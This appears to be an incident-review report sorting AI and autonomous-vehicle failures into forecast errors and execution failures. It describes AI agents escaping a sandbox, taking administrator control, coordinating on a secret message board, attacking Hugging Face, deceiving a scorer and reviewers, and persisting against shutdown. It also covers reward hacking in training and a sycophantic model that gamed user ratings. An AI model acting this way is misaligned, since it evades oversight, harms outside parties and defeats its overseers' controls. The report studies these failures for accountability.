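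The published reviews don't establish whether Cruise's hazard analysis, its study of what could go wrong and how the car should respond, covered a person trapped under the vehicle. Exponent and the law firm Quinn Emanuel, whose report Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator, both left safety engineering out of scope. The recall report shows that Cruise had planned for collisions after which the car should stay still. Staff used the phrase "insane hypothetical" when discussing whether the car could have tracked a pedestrian through a crash like this one, which suggests that they hadn't planned for one. But the phrase referred to how she landed in the car's path, not to what the car should do with somebody underneath. If the hazard analysis required a check for a trapped person and the engineers left it out, the verdict changes to execution failure.

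After the crash, Cruise searched its driving records, ran simulations and estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles. Outsiders can't tell how large the forecast error was without knowing the rate Cruise had assumed beforehand. Miles are also an awkward measure of exposure because this fault could appear only after a collision. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), which closed the federal road safety regulator's investigation, counts 1,113 reports of conflicts between Cruise cars and pedestrians but only five collisions. Cruise had very little evidence about what its cars did after hitting a pedestrian, despite having plenty about how they avoided pedestrians.

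Whether the car could have avoided hitting the pedestrian at all depends on the standard used to judge it afterward. Cruise's summary says the car "unavoidably struck her". According to Koopman, Exponent calculated that braking as soon as she entered the lane, 0.78 seconds before impact, would have prevented any contact. A computer could have reacted that fast but a human driver couldn't, so Cruise's statement holds only if the car is judged by the standard of a human driver.

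Cruise's handling of the aftermath was an execution failure. Staff set aside its response playbook as "too manually intensive", and the incident team at first rated the crash as minor. Cruise's mandatory report to NHTSA the next day left out the dragging, although more than 100 employees knew about it before that day's meetings with officials. Remote assistance staff had connected to the car within five seconds, while it was still moving, but Fortune (2024) reports that the internal investigation couldn't establish exactly what they saw.

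California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, accusing the company of failing to disclose the dragging. Cruise paused its driverless fleet, recalled the software in 950 vehicles and cut its workforce by 24%. It had ceased operations by the time NHTSA closed its investigation in January 2025. Koopman argues that the failure to disclose, more than the crash, forced Cruise to shut down its service. If so, most of the damage to the company came from execution failures rather than from the forecast error that injured the pedestrian.

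### OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The company wanted to make the model's personality more intuitive and expected the change to be fairly subtle. Instead, the model became sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI recognized the problem within two days of completing the release. It changed the system prompt late on Sunday, April 27, and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The rollback took about 24 hours.

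In a short post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, followed on May 2, 2025. OpenAI trains its models partly with reward signals, which are scores the model is trained to raise. The GPT‑4o update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was that these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Neither post reports retraining the model without one of the changes.

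The second post also describes what OpenAI knew before the launch:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Offline evaluations, run on prepared sets of questions | Generally good |
| A/B tests, which gave the update to a small number of users | Users seemed to like it |
| Hands-on testing by internal experts | Some felt the model was slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy |
| Evaluation of sycophancy | None in the launch process |

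The missing evaluation left a gap in what OpenAI measured. The A/B tests made the gap worse because they included the same thumbs-up ratings that OpenAI had used in training. A model that had learned to please people would tend to get good ratings, so this fault would help it pass the tests.

OpenAI also overruled a warning from its testers. The update had good test results, and OpenAI had to decide whether to hold it back because of the testers' subjective impressions. According to the post, "we decided to launch the model". The post does not name any person or committee that made the decision.

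These two failures are connected, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose one update in ten is bad, and some testers feel uneasy about 80% of bad updates and 30% of good ones. Their unease raises the probability that an update is bad from 10% to 23%. If managers believe that 90% of good updates and only 20% of bad ones pass A/B tests, a pass lowers their estimate to 6%, and launching looks reasonable. But if flattering models pass as often as good ones, a pass provides no evidence that the update is good, and the probability stays at 23%. Managers who didn't know about this flaw in the tests would have had an apparently good reason to overrule the testers.

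The verdict is forecast error, and OpenAI could probably have avoided much of it. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while", and research on related problems was under way, but nobody had turned that research into a launch test. There is no sign of an execution failure by the team. The evaluations that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users, and OpenAI describes no rule that gave testers a veto. It has since committed to blocking launches over behavior problems even when the only evidence is qualitative, so if it overruled a similar warning about behavior today, that could be an execution failure. (The model also broke OpenAI's Model Spec, which discourages sycophancy, but as in the long-horizon cases this counts as forecast error.)

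The commitment could also block good updates. In the invented example, a rule that any unease blocks a launch would hold back three in ten of them. OpenAI would need a record of its testers' past warnings to know whether the tradeoff is worthwhile, but it had released only five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year.

OpenAI's first post didn't mention the testers' unease or the missing evaluation. A reviewer who had read only that post would have recorded a training mistake that nobody noticed. Even the second post leaves out how many testers objected, what they wrote, how large the A/B test was and how much more sycophantic the model had become. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, but OpenAI doesn't estimate how many received harmful advice. OpenAI could still supply some of this missing information by running its new sycophancy evaluation on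 the old and updated versions of the model, which would also show whether the evaluation would have caught the problem.

### Anthropic's three infrastructure bugs

Anthropic runs its Claude models on three kinds of computer chips and aims to give users the same quality on all of them. In August and early September 2025, it fell short because of three bugs, which Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes:

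- From August 5, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for an upcoming version that could read much longer texts.
- From August 25, misconfigured servers occasionally produced Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, or syntax errors in code.
- In late August, new code exposed a fault in a compiler, the software that translates programs into instructions for the chips. As a result, the system sometimes dropped the most probable next word from consideration.

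The size of the routing problem depends on whether one counts requests or users, and on which platform. At first the bug affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On August 29, Anthropic made a routine change to how it spread traffic across its servers, and the share then rose to a peak of 16% on August 31. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message go to the wrong server. The peak was 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's cloud service and below 0.0004% on Google's.

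At the initial 0.8% rate, someone who sent 44 independent requests would have had a 30% chance that at least one went to the wrong server. In practice, if a user's first message went to the wrong server, later ones tended to go to the same server, so the bad responses were concentrated on fewer people.

Anthropic's earlier notices gave a milder impression. *Model output quality* (2025), a September 9 entry on the company's status page, said that the routing bug had degraded "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests. It also said that the impact had increased from August 29, but the 16% figure first appeared in the postmortem eight days later.

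The bugs were mostly execution failures, because Anthropic's systems departed from a standard the company had set. This is clearest for the misrouted requests and the misconfigured servers. The compiler case is more mixed. In December 2024, engineers added a workaround for a related fault, and in August 2025 they removed it because they believed they had fixed the root cause. That belief was a mistaken forecast. It is hard to say whether they should have known better, since the bug came and went depending on details such as whether debugging tools were on.

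Anthropic also relied on a forecast that its evaluations would reveal any serious loss of quality. They didn't, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. A fault is also hard to detect when it affects only a small share of requests. Suppose that sending a request to the wrong server lowers the chance of a correct answer by 10 percentage points, and that Claude normally gets about half of the test questions right. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, the average score falls by 0.08 points, and an evaluation would need about 1.6 million questions for that drop to be twice the standard error. With 16% misrouted, the score falls by 1.6 points and about 3,900 questions are enough.

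Checking the routing directly would take far less work. If staff looked up which server handled each of 400 randomly chosen requests, they would have a 96% chance of finding at least one misrouted request even at the 0.8% rate. Anthropic's main remedies were more sensitive evaluations and continuous quality tests on its production systems. These address the forecast about detection, but a routing check would find this execution failure sooner.

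Other obstacles delayed the diagnosis. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read, and the three bugs produced different symptoms on different platforms. When complaints spiked on August 29, staff didn't immediately connect them with that day's traffic change. The postmortem doesn't include an estimate of how much worse the affected answers were, or the share of requests affected by the other two bugs. Even so, it is unusually detailed. In a blog post welcoming it, software developer Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's remark that the company doesn't typically share this much about its infrastructure.

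### Claude Code in spring 2026

Seven months later, Anthropic published *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 23, 2026), which attributes users' complaints about another loss of quality to three changes that only partly overlapped. Each change needs to be assessed separately for forecast error and execution failure.

On March 4, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium because the model sometimes thought for so long that the program appeared frozen. Its tests had shown "slightly lower intelligence" and much shorter delays on most tasks, and a message in the product explained the change. Users complained, and Anthropic reversed it on April 7. This was a forecast error, because Anthropic followed its plan and expected some loss of quality but misjudged which trade-off its users wanted. The reversal is not clear evidence of what most users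 preferred, however, since most had kept the medium setting even after Anthropic made the alternatives more visible. They may have been satisfied, or they may not have noticed.

On March 26, Anthropic released a change meant to save users money. If a session had been idle for more than an hour, the program was supposed to delete the model's older reasoning once. Because of a bug, it kept deleting reasoning on every later turn, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10. The bug was an execution failure, since the program didn't do what its designers had specified. The change had passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of tests, and use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated experiments made the bug hard to reproduce, one of them by suppressing it in most command-line sessions.

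Anthropic then ran a replay test, giving its automated reviewer the faulty code again with the related code it needed for context. Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 didn't. But Opus 4.7 came out on April 16, three weeks after the faulty change, so its success shows what a better plan could do. Opus 4.6's failure suggests that giving the older model more context would not have been enough. One bug is a very small sample, and Anthropic doesn't say how often Opus 4.7 raises false alarms on sound code.

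On April 16, Anthropic added an instruction that limited Claude to 25 words between tool calls and usually 100 words in a final answer. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. After complaints, Anthropic removed instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on April 20. This was a forecast error caused by testing too narrowly. If Anthropic ran dozens of evaluations, one might show such a drop by chance, but the drop in both models makes that less likely.

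None of the three changes was active between April 10 and April 16, except for users who hadn't yet installed the fix. If these changes caused most of the complaints, complaints should have fallen that week and risen again afterward. Anthropic has the data to test this but didn't publish the result.

In September 2025, Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations and continuous testing of its production systems, yet in spring 2026 its evaluations again failed at first to reproduce what users were reporting. Anthropic doesn't say in the new document whether it had kept those promises. Breaking them would be an execution failure, whereas if Anthropic had kept them, the remedies rested on a wrong forecast of where the next fault would appear. The 2026 changes affected the software around the model but not Anthropic's API, the interface that outside programs use, so tests that went only through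 the API would have found nothing wrong.

Fortune (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying it had documented the technical causes "in full". Anthropic described the causes thoroughly but didn't say what share of sessions each change affected or how much quality fell at medium effort. Without those figures, a reviewer can classify the three faults but can't tell which did the most harm. The explanation also came about seven weeks after the first change, and until then users had to guess whether the problem was their own. LeadDev's *How Anthropic’s silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) criticizes this delay.

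### The cases compared

The table lists the three Claude Code changes separately because a single verdict on all three would be wrong for at least one.

| Case | Forecast | Plan | Execution | Measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise, 2023 | Wrong: engineers expected the car to recognize the type of collision | Let the car move again without a human check; the hazard analysis isn't public | Software apparently ran as built; staff abandoned the response playbook | Very few collisions to learn from |
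| GPT-4o, April 2025 | Wrong: OpenAI expected a subtle change | No sycophancy evaluation and no known veto for testers | No known departure by staff | A/B tests probably favored the fault |
| Claude, August and September 2025 | Wrong about detection | Same quality on all chips | Failed through three bugs | Evaluations too insensitive |
| Claude Code, reasoning effort | Wrong about what users wanted | Medium effort by default | As planned | Tests showed a loss of quality, with no published figure |
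| Claude Code, deleted reasoning | Wrong about detection | Delete old reasoning once | Failed: deleted it at every turn | Internal experiments helped hide the bug |
| Claude Code, word limits | Wrong: Anthropic expected no loss of quality | Shorter answers | As planned | Original tests missed a 3% drop |

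## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026, cause by cause

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which disclosed the breach on July 16, 2026. OpenAI didn't find evidence that its agents were responsible until July 20. On August 26, OpenAI published a technical report on the causes, and Wijk and colleagues, from METR and Redwood Research, published what they had learned about the agents' behavior. The two accounts contain enough dated evidence to sort most of the causes into forecast error and execution failure, although OpenAI is the only source for several of them.

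### Timeline and scale

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| April 20 | An agent writes a stray file to OpenAI's internal package service, which supplies agents with software |
| May 12 | During training, an agent leaves a note in the service asking other agents for a missing file; others soon add notes, creating a message board |
| Late May | Agents reach the internet against the rules, and an internal team notices this and some activity on the board |
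| June 27 | A security tool raises an alert; responders trace it to agents in a hacking test, and on-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
| July 5 | After the package service fails, OpenAI opens a security incident and finds that agents had taken administrator control of the service |
| July 7 | OpenAI resumes hacking tests with a rebuilt service |
| July 8 | Agents get back onto the internet and start a new message board |
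| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| July 19 | Another security alert leads OpenAI to investigate and begin stopping the tests |
| July 21 | OpenAI publicly discloses its role |

The agents left the test environment by exploiting previously unknown flaws in the package service. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of them on ExploitGym, a public test of whether models can turn known software flaws into working attacks. About 1,200 used the new message board and posted more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model.

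At Hugging Face, the agents ran code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that agents also read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's own systems.

OpenAI's first account of the motive, in its July 21 disclosure, was incomplete. It described the models as "hyperfocused" on finding a solution to the test (OpenAI, 2026). Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had worked out how to produce the expected answer to any task within hours of starting the board. But the agents had read the ExploitGym paper and believed a scorer would check whether they had used the intended flaw. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool that scorer. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have submitted their answers and passed.

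### What OpenAI had expected

OpenAI's technical report doesn't include a forecast written before the tests, so a reviewer has to infer one from the design of the test environment. OpenAI says its controls reflected its "understanding of the threat at the time". It designed them to prevent unauthorized outbound traffic and to track what models did on the network.

OpenAI had therefore foreseen that a model might try to escape. It apparently hadn't foreseen that agents on separate tasks would cooperate, or that they would escape through a supporting service. It intended most agents to work alone, yet many test environments shared one login for a package service whose design didn't keep users separate. OpenAI now urges other organizations to stop assuming that a sophisticated attack needs continuous human direction, which suggests it had assumed this too.

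OpenAI implicitly forecast that agents without their usual cyber safeguards would do no harm outside its sandbox. Anthropic's similar forecast went untested because of a misconfiguration, but OpenAI's sandbox was apparently set up as designed, and the agents still broke out. OpenAI's forecast was therefore wrong, unless it assumed that the agents would stay inside the sandbox, which would have made it useless.

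The forecast also assumed part of what the test was supposed to measure. OpenAI ran ExploitGym to find out how well its models could exploit software, but trusting the sandbox meant assuming they couldn't exploit the sandbox's own software. A careful forecast would have allowed for a surprisingly high result. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* mentions AI safety experts who took the incident as a sign that OpenAI's models had reached "critical" hacking ability, the top level in OpenAI's safety framework. A reviewer would want to know what level OpenAI had given the research model before July, and whether that rating required extra precautions.

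### The causes sorted

In the table, high confidence means a chance of roughly 90% or more that OpenAI's full records would support the classification. Moderate means 60% to 90%, and low means below 60%. "Plan" marks a gap in the safety plan, a kind of forecast error whose remedy is a new control.

| Cause | Classification | Confidence | Evidence that could change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controls designed for a weaker threat | Forecast | High | An internal rule that already required stronger isolation |
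| Unknown software flaws | Forecast | High for May, moderate for July | A required security test that staff skipped |
| No chain-of-thought monitors on these tests | Plan | Moderate | A policy that required them |
| Tasks that no model had solved | Forecast, partly avoidable | Moderate | A required check for broken tasks |
| Training that rewarded cheating | Forecast until late May, mixed afterward | Low | Retraining without the rewarded cheating |
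| Warnings that staff didn't escalate | Mixed, mainly execution | Moderate | The wording of OpenAI's incident response plan |

The table doesn't give each cause a share of the harm. Removing any one of several causes would probably have prevented the breach, so the shares would add up to far more than 100%.

### Flaws that nobody knew about

OpenAI couldn't have patched a flaw that nobody had discovered, and it says it had tested and validated the sandbox. Under the nuclear regulator's test, the individual flaws probably weren't reasonably foreseeable. But OpenAI could have foreseen that complex software would contain some unknown flaw, and its plan relied too heavily on one service having none. OpenAI now advises against assuming that any single control is robust.

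Bad luck is a poor explanation for the escapes. If OpenAI had estimated a 1% chance of an escape each week, that would have implied about a 0.5% chance of two or more independent escapes in the eleven weeks between the first stray file and July 8. Yet agents reached the internet in May and again in July, after OpenAI had closed the routes it knew about. On July 9, two agents independently took control of the machines that hosted their sandboxes. The escapes weren't fully independent, since OpenAI had trained the research model while the earlier routes were open. But that dependence would mean the model had learned to look for a way out, which also makes luck a less likely explanation.

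Besides unknown flaws, the agents exploited a publicly disclosed one, which they used on July 19 to take over a machine inside OpenAI. If OpenAI had a deadline for installing the fix and missed it, that was an execution failure, but the takeover happened too late to have contributed to the Hugging Face breach.

### Tests without monitors

OpenAI wanted to measure its models' full hacking ability, which is a good reason to switch off a classifier that blocks hacking. It doesn't explain why there was no chain-of-thought monitor, because a monitor that only reads and raises alarms doesn't affect the score.

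OpenAI gives a more ordinary explanation, which is that it had concentrated its monitoring on internal coding agents rather than research. These tests were outside the plan's scope, so the missing monitor was a gap in the plan. The gap probably had serious consequences, since OpenAI's later replay indicated that its August monitor would have raised an alarm more than a day before the breach.

The same classification may not apply to training. The first message board appeared during training, and OpenAI says it was already monitoring many of its most advanced training runs. It doesn't say whether those included the runs that produced the research model. If they did, either the monitors missed weeks of messages, which would be a forecast error about how well the monitors worked, or they raised alarms that nobody acted on, which would be an execution failure.

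OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring for all training and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. Running such a test without a monitor would now be an execution failure.

### Tasks that no model had solved

ExploitGym has 898 tasks, and before the incident no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of them, or 22%. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. A task from the unsolved group was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as one of the other 700:

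(0.93 / 198) ÷ (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47.

Part of this difference may arise because an agent that solves its task stops, while one with an impossible task keeps working and has more time to find the board. OpenAI found that agents with larger reasoning budgets (more text in which to reason) were more likely to join the board, and it gave some agents far larger budgets than its products allow. A forecast based on agents' behavior with ordinary budgets would have been too low, like the third hypothetical lab's, and this would be an input error.

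The number of tasks never solved may differ from the number that are impossible. Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate by ExploitGym's creators that 30% to 40% of the target programs can't be exploited through the intended flaw. If the same share of tasks is impossible, that is between about 270 and 360 tasks, well above 198. The estimate may be too high. But OpenAI's scorer checked only the answer, not how the agent found it, so some of the tasks counted as solved may have been impossible ones on which a model cheated.

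OpenAI could have anticipated part of this problem. Willison dates the ExploitGym paper to May 11, almost two months before the July tests. If the creators' estimate was in it, OpenAI could have removed the doubtful tasks or told agents they were allowed to give up. OpenAI's own training runs contained evidence about how an agent would react to an impossible task, which knowing the task was impossible wouldn't have revealed. On May 8, an agent needed files it couldn't reach and tried to break into the package service to get them. OpenAI doesn't say whether anyone noticed at the time.

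The agents were also disobeying instructions. According to Wijk and colleagues, their tasks included an instruction to use only the intended flaw and a warning that they would fail otherwise. OpenAI presumably expected them to comply, so this counts as forecast error. Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI left the exact prompt out of its report. Without it, outsiders can't judge how clearly OpenAI told the agents to stay away from outside systems.

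### Training that rewarded cheating

In one training task, OpenAI asked an agent to recreate a software library without seeing the original. The agent found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a reward, which made similar behavior more likely. In another task, OpenAI told an agent to give a social media post a particular timestamp, but the website had no way to set one. The agent gave itself full control of the machine and changed the time.

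OpenAI also searched one of the research model's training runs for unauthorized messages between agents. The overall rate stayed fairly flat, but the rate of serious cases, such as agents sharing data they shouldn't have, rose sharply. OpenAI believes the behavior developed from legitimate training in which agents work together through an official tool. A reviewer who tracked only the overall rate would have missed the rise in serious cases.

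Nobody at OpenAI intended to teach the model to cheat, so this began as a forecast error. It was partly avoidable because OpenAI had studied reward hacking for a decade. OpenAI says it has patched the vast majority of the reward hacks it has observed, but that some slip through as tasks and models become more complex.

The classification is less clear after late May. By then an internal team had seen agents using the board and the internet, and OpenAI kept training the research model while it still had access to both. Some of the model's later habits may therefore result from the missed warning. If reviewers re-run the forecast and treat those habits as evidence of a wrong assumption about the model, they would count part of an execution failure as input error.

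Confidence about the role of training is low because nobody outside OpenAI has checked it, and Wijk and colleagues' investigation didn't cover it. OpenAI says only that the rewarded behavior "may have contributed". Its evidence is that the behavior became more common during training and then appeared in the incident.

### Warnings that went nowhere

OpenAI had at least three chances to stop or change the tests. In late May, one of its teams saw that agents had reached the internet without permission. OpenAI doesn't say what the team did next, but the news hadn't reached the leaders of the response by July 5. It is also unclear whether any rule required the team to report it. If a rule did, this was an execution failure, and otherwise it was a gap in the plan.

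The response to the June 27 alert is harder to excuse because the alarm worked. Responders found that agents were using the package service to exchange messages and to get into the network, and on-call staff still saw no need to stop the run. They may have reasoned that hacking was expected in a hacking test. If the plan left the decision to their judgment, they followed it and made a bad forecast, but if it required them to contain any unauthorized movement through the network, they broke it.

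By July 5, responders knew that agents had taken administrator control of the package service. OpenAI took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the known route and reported the flaw to the vendor. Three early attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service failed. But the leaders in charge didn't know how significant the message board was, although other staff had seen it in late May and again eight days earlier. The tests resumed without chain-of-thought monitors.

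OpenAI's technical report says that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, while its summary, published the same day, says they "should have". The nuclear regulator's test covers both whether a failure could have been prevented and whether it should have been. With "could have", OpenAI concedes that it had the chance to prevent the breach, and with "should have", that it fell short of a standard, which it doesn't specify.

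The law may not supply that standard. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (2026) notes that the EU's AI Act requires companies to secure their riskiest general-purpose models and report serious incidents. But those duties begin when a model goes on the market, and OpenAI never released the research model.

OpenAI's remedies suggest that its rules were vague. It is adding a procedure for misaligned models to its incident response plan, with set triggers for escalating a concern and clearer rules about who can stop a run. If the old plan did not cover these points, part of the failure was a gap in the plan. Internal documents could show whether it covered them, and Sabin reports that Alabama's attorney general has sent OpenAI a subpoena.

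Even if the response plan was vague, OpenAI had clearly required these tests to run in isolation. Once staff knew that the isolation had failed, continuing the tests departed from the plan. This is the main reason to classify the missed warnings as execution failure.

### How the verdict changes with the date

An example with invented numbers shows how much the warnings should have changed OpenAI's forecast. The chance that the tests would harm an outsider is the chance that agents get out multiplied by the chance that they do harm once out.

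| Date | Agents get out | Harm if they get out | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | 1% | 20% | 0.2% |
| Late May, with the route open | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| June 27, after the alert | 100% | 40% | 40% |
| July 7, after the repairs | 30% | 40% | 12% |

In April, the forecast was wrong but defensible. A stray file in a package service was a weak warning, and there is no sign that anyone had noticed it.

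The forecast became indefensible in late May, because an event forecast as unlikely had already happened. OpenAI needed to close the route, stop the affected runs or make a new forecast that assumed agents could reach the internet. The reports give no sign that OpenAI did any of these until July. From late May on, the main fault was failing to act on what staff knew.

A reviewer judging individual leaders of the July response would reach a milder verdict than one judging OpenAI. The leaders can fairly say that nobody had told them about the message board. But the nuclear regulator's test is what the company could have foreseen, and one team's failure to tell another doesn't excuse the company.

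The decision of July 7 involved both forecast error and execution failure. OpenAI had closed the known routes and apparently believed it had restored the isolation, so resuming the tests didn't openly depart from the plan. The forecast behind that decision was wrong again, and agents were back on the internet just after midnight UTC on July 8. But the decision-makers lacked the observations from May and June. In the invented example, the risk on July 7 is 60 times the April figure even after the repairs, and leaders who knew that would probably have insisted on monitors.

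The closest parallel to the July breach is the hypothetical team that skipped a required evaluation and therefore forecast too little harm. That team's execution failure caused its forecast error, and the same is probably true of the July breach (moderate confidence). The escape in May was only a forecast error.

### OpenAI's "outlier scenario"

OpenAI attributes the agents' behavior to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events", namely impossible tasks, models that kept trying for a long time, and messages that led other models away from their goals. If each had an independent 5% chance of occurring in a test, all three would occur together in about one in 8,000 tests.

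The causes weren't independent, and by July none of them was rare. More than a fifth of the tasks had never been solved, so every full run of the test included many unsolved tasks. OpenAI had deliberately trained the research model to persist. Agents had been leaving one another messages since May, and they built a new message board within about a day of the restart. The combination was close to certain given this model, this test and this package service.

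The scale of the incident is a better argument for calling it an outlier. In a July 28 update to its first disclosure, OpenAI said it had found no other activity of similar severity or scale, and most of the agents it launched never used the board. Smaller incidents of the same general kind are more common. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute reported some from their own tests, as did Meta, according to Sabin. By July, OpenAI had no good reason to be surprised that some agents got out, though it could reasonably not have expected 700 agents to attack one company.

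OpenAI also admits that weaknesses in how it escalated early warnings contributed to the incident. This admission fits the sorted causes better than the "outlier" label does.

### An incident-response failure

Some security analysts treat that weakness as the main problem. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) quotes Jake Williams, one of the advisory firm's experts, who argues that OpenAI's security team knew agents were exploiting the package service and still didn't add monitoring that would catch the next attempt. He calls this "nothing short of negligence".

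The evidence from July 5 to July 8 supports Williams on monitoring. OpenAI stopped the tests, repaired the flaw and restarted, and the agents found another way out within a day, so repairing individual flaws wasn't enough. Stopping the run on June 27 might not have been enough either if OpenAI had then restarted it with the same model, tasks and monitoring. An adequate response would have had to change at least one of the three.

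The published evidence isn't enough to show negligence, which depends on what a competent team would have done with the same information. OpenAI hasn't published what the on-call staff saw or what their instructions required. Negligence would also explain only why OpenAI didn't stop the agents, not why hundreds of them attacked a company unrelated to their instructions.

### A deeper alignment problem

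In *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that OpenAI treats the problem as "mostly prosaic", meaning that ordinary engineering can fix it. He also stresses that staff saw the message board in May and let the work continue.

The agents' conduct gives this reading some support. Wijk and colleagues count 533 agents as active on the board when the attack took off, and more than 90% of them joined in. They realized that the attack was out of scope and unethical, but thought it would help their peers. OpenAI describes one case in which an agent hesitated because nobody had authorized it to harm real infrastructure. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as permission. A stronger sandbox would have contained these agents, but they would have been just as willing to attack.

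Other evidence points toward a more limited problem. Some agents refused to take part, and one called the attack "clearly unethical". In the cases Wijk and colleagues saw, agents that reasoned about tampering with their transcripts wanted to fool the automated scorer, not people. They may still have deceived people in other ways, since one agent submitted a malicious code change to Hugging Face under a false, harmless-looking description. If OpenAI's hundredfold reduction with production instructions holds up, it also suggests the behavior depends heavily on the setting. The small share of attackers running on GPT-5.6 Sol is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the agents launched ran on that model.

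A deeper alignment problem would be part of the forecast error, because OpenAI expected its models to stay within their tasks and they didn't. It would also make fixes to training more important than fixes to escalation. If the problem was more ordinary, isolation and monitoring should bring the models' attempts to go outside their tasks close to zero. If it was deeper, future models will keep making such attempts in new settings, and OpenAI's monitors should detect them even when the sandbox holds.

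In *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, Jackson and Ford (2026) are mainly concerned that OpenAI decided what outsiders could investigate. This doesn't add a cause to the table, but it lowers confidence in the rows on training and missed warnings, which no outsider has checked.

### METR's earlier forecast

METR's Frontier Risk Report, in which OpenAI took part, had warned in May that small rogue deployments were plausible and would become substantially more robust within months. OpenAI therefore already had an outside forecast of a similar risk when its team saw agents on the internet, which makes the failure to revise its own forecast harder to defend.

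The incident broadly fits METR's forecast. The agents ran a large project of their own without permission, although people had launched them, so the deployment wasn't rogue from the start. The first board lasted nearly eight weeks and the second about eleven days before OpenAI acted against it. METR's assessment covered the models of February and March, and OpenAI later began the training runs that produced the research model. The incident is therefore better evidence about the predicted trend than about METR's judgment of the earlier models.

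METR's claim that agents couldn't keep a deployment going against a determined shutdown also held up reasonably well. The July 5 investigation isn't a fair test, because the responders were looking into a failed service and didn't know that agents were organizing. On July 19, OpenAI began stopping the tests less than six hours after the alert, and by the next day it had removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created. It reported on July 23 that it had shut down all work involving that family of models, but six days later it found one more version still running.

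## Hindsight, incentives and the independence of reviewers

Everyone who now judges what OpenAI's staff did in May and June 2026 knows that agents broke into Hugging Face in July. Psychologists have shown that knowing the outcome distorts judgment, even among experts. Reviewers may also benefit from a particular verdict, and outside reviewers usually depend on the company for their evidence.

### What knowing the outcome does to a reviewer

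In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people a short account of an unfamiliar event, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, with four possible endings. He left one group unaware of the ending and told each of four other groups that a different one had happened. Everyone then estimated how likely each ending had been. People who didn't know the ending gave a British victory a 34% chance, while those told the British had won gave it 57%. In another experiment, Fischhoff asked people who had been told an ending to answer as if they didn't know it, and their estimates for that ending were still too high.

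In an incident review, hindsight bias raises the reviewer's estimate of what a competent team would have forecast. The second hypothetical lab forecast 1 harmful action, a competent team would have forecast 3, and a forecast made with full hindsight would have been 8. If knowing the outcome leads the reviewer to think a competent team would have forecast 6, the avoidable forecast error rises from 2 to 5 and the unavoidable part falls from 5 to 2. Hindsight bias also makes bad luck seem a less likely explanation than it was.

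In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995), Kamin and Rachlinski asked people whether a city should pay for an extra precaution against flooding, a decision much like a lab's choice of safeguards. One group considered the evidence at an imagined hearing before any flood, and 24% favored the precaution. Another group considered matching evidence at an imagined trial after a flood, and 57% found the city negligent for not taking it.

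Hindsight could also distort a review of the lab that left out a $50,000 monitor. The monitor was worth buying only if the chance of an incident exceeded about 2.6% a quarter. A team that estimated the chance at 2% had a good reason to go without it, but a reviewer who decides after the incident that the chance was 4% will call the same decision careless.

Even a reviewer who gets the probabilities right can judge a decision by its result. Baron and Hershey (1988) showed this in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, five studies in which students rated other people's decisions. In one case, a doctor goes ahead with a heart operation that would relieve a patient's pain and add about five years of life, but kills 8% of patients. The students knew everything the doctor had known. They still rated such decisions as better thought out when the results were good, although those who were asked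 said results shouldn't count.

Outcome bias makes reviewers too harsh after harm and too lenient when nothing happens. If an engineer pauses a monitor without permission, that is an execution failure whether or not an agent does damage while the monitor is off. But a reviewer is likely to condemn the pause if there was damage and excuse it if there wasn't, so a lab's record of execution failures may depend mostly on luck.

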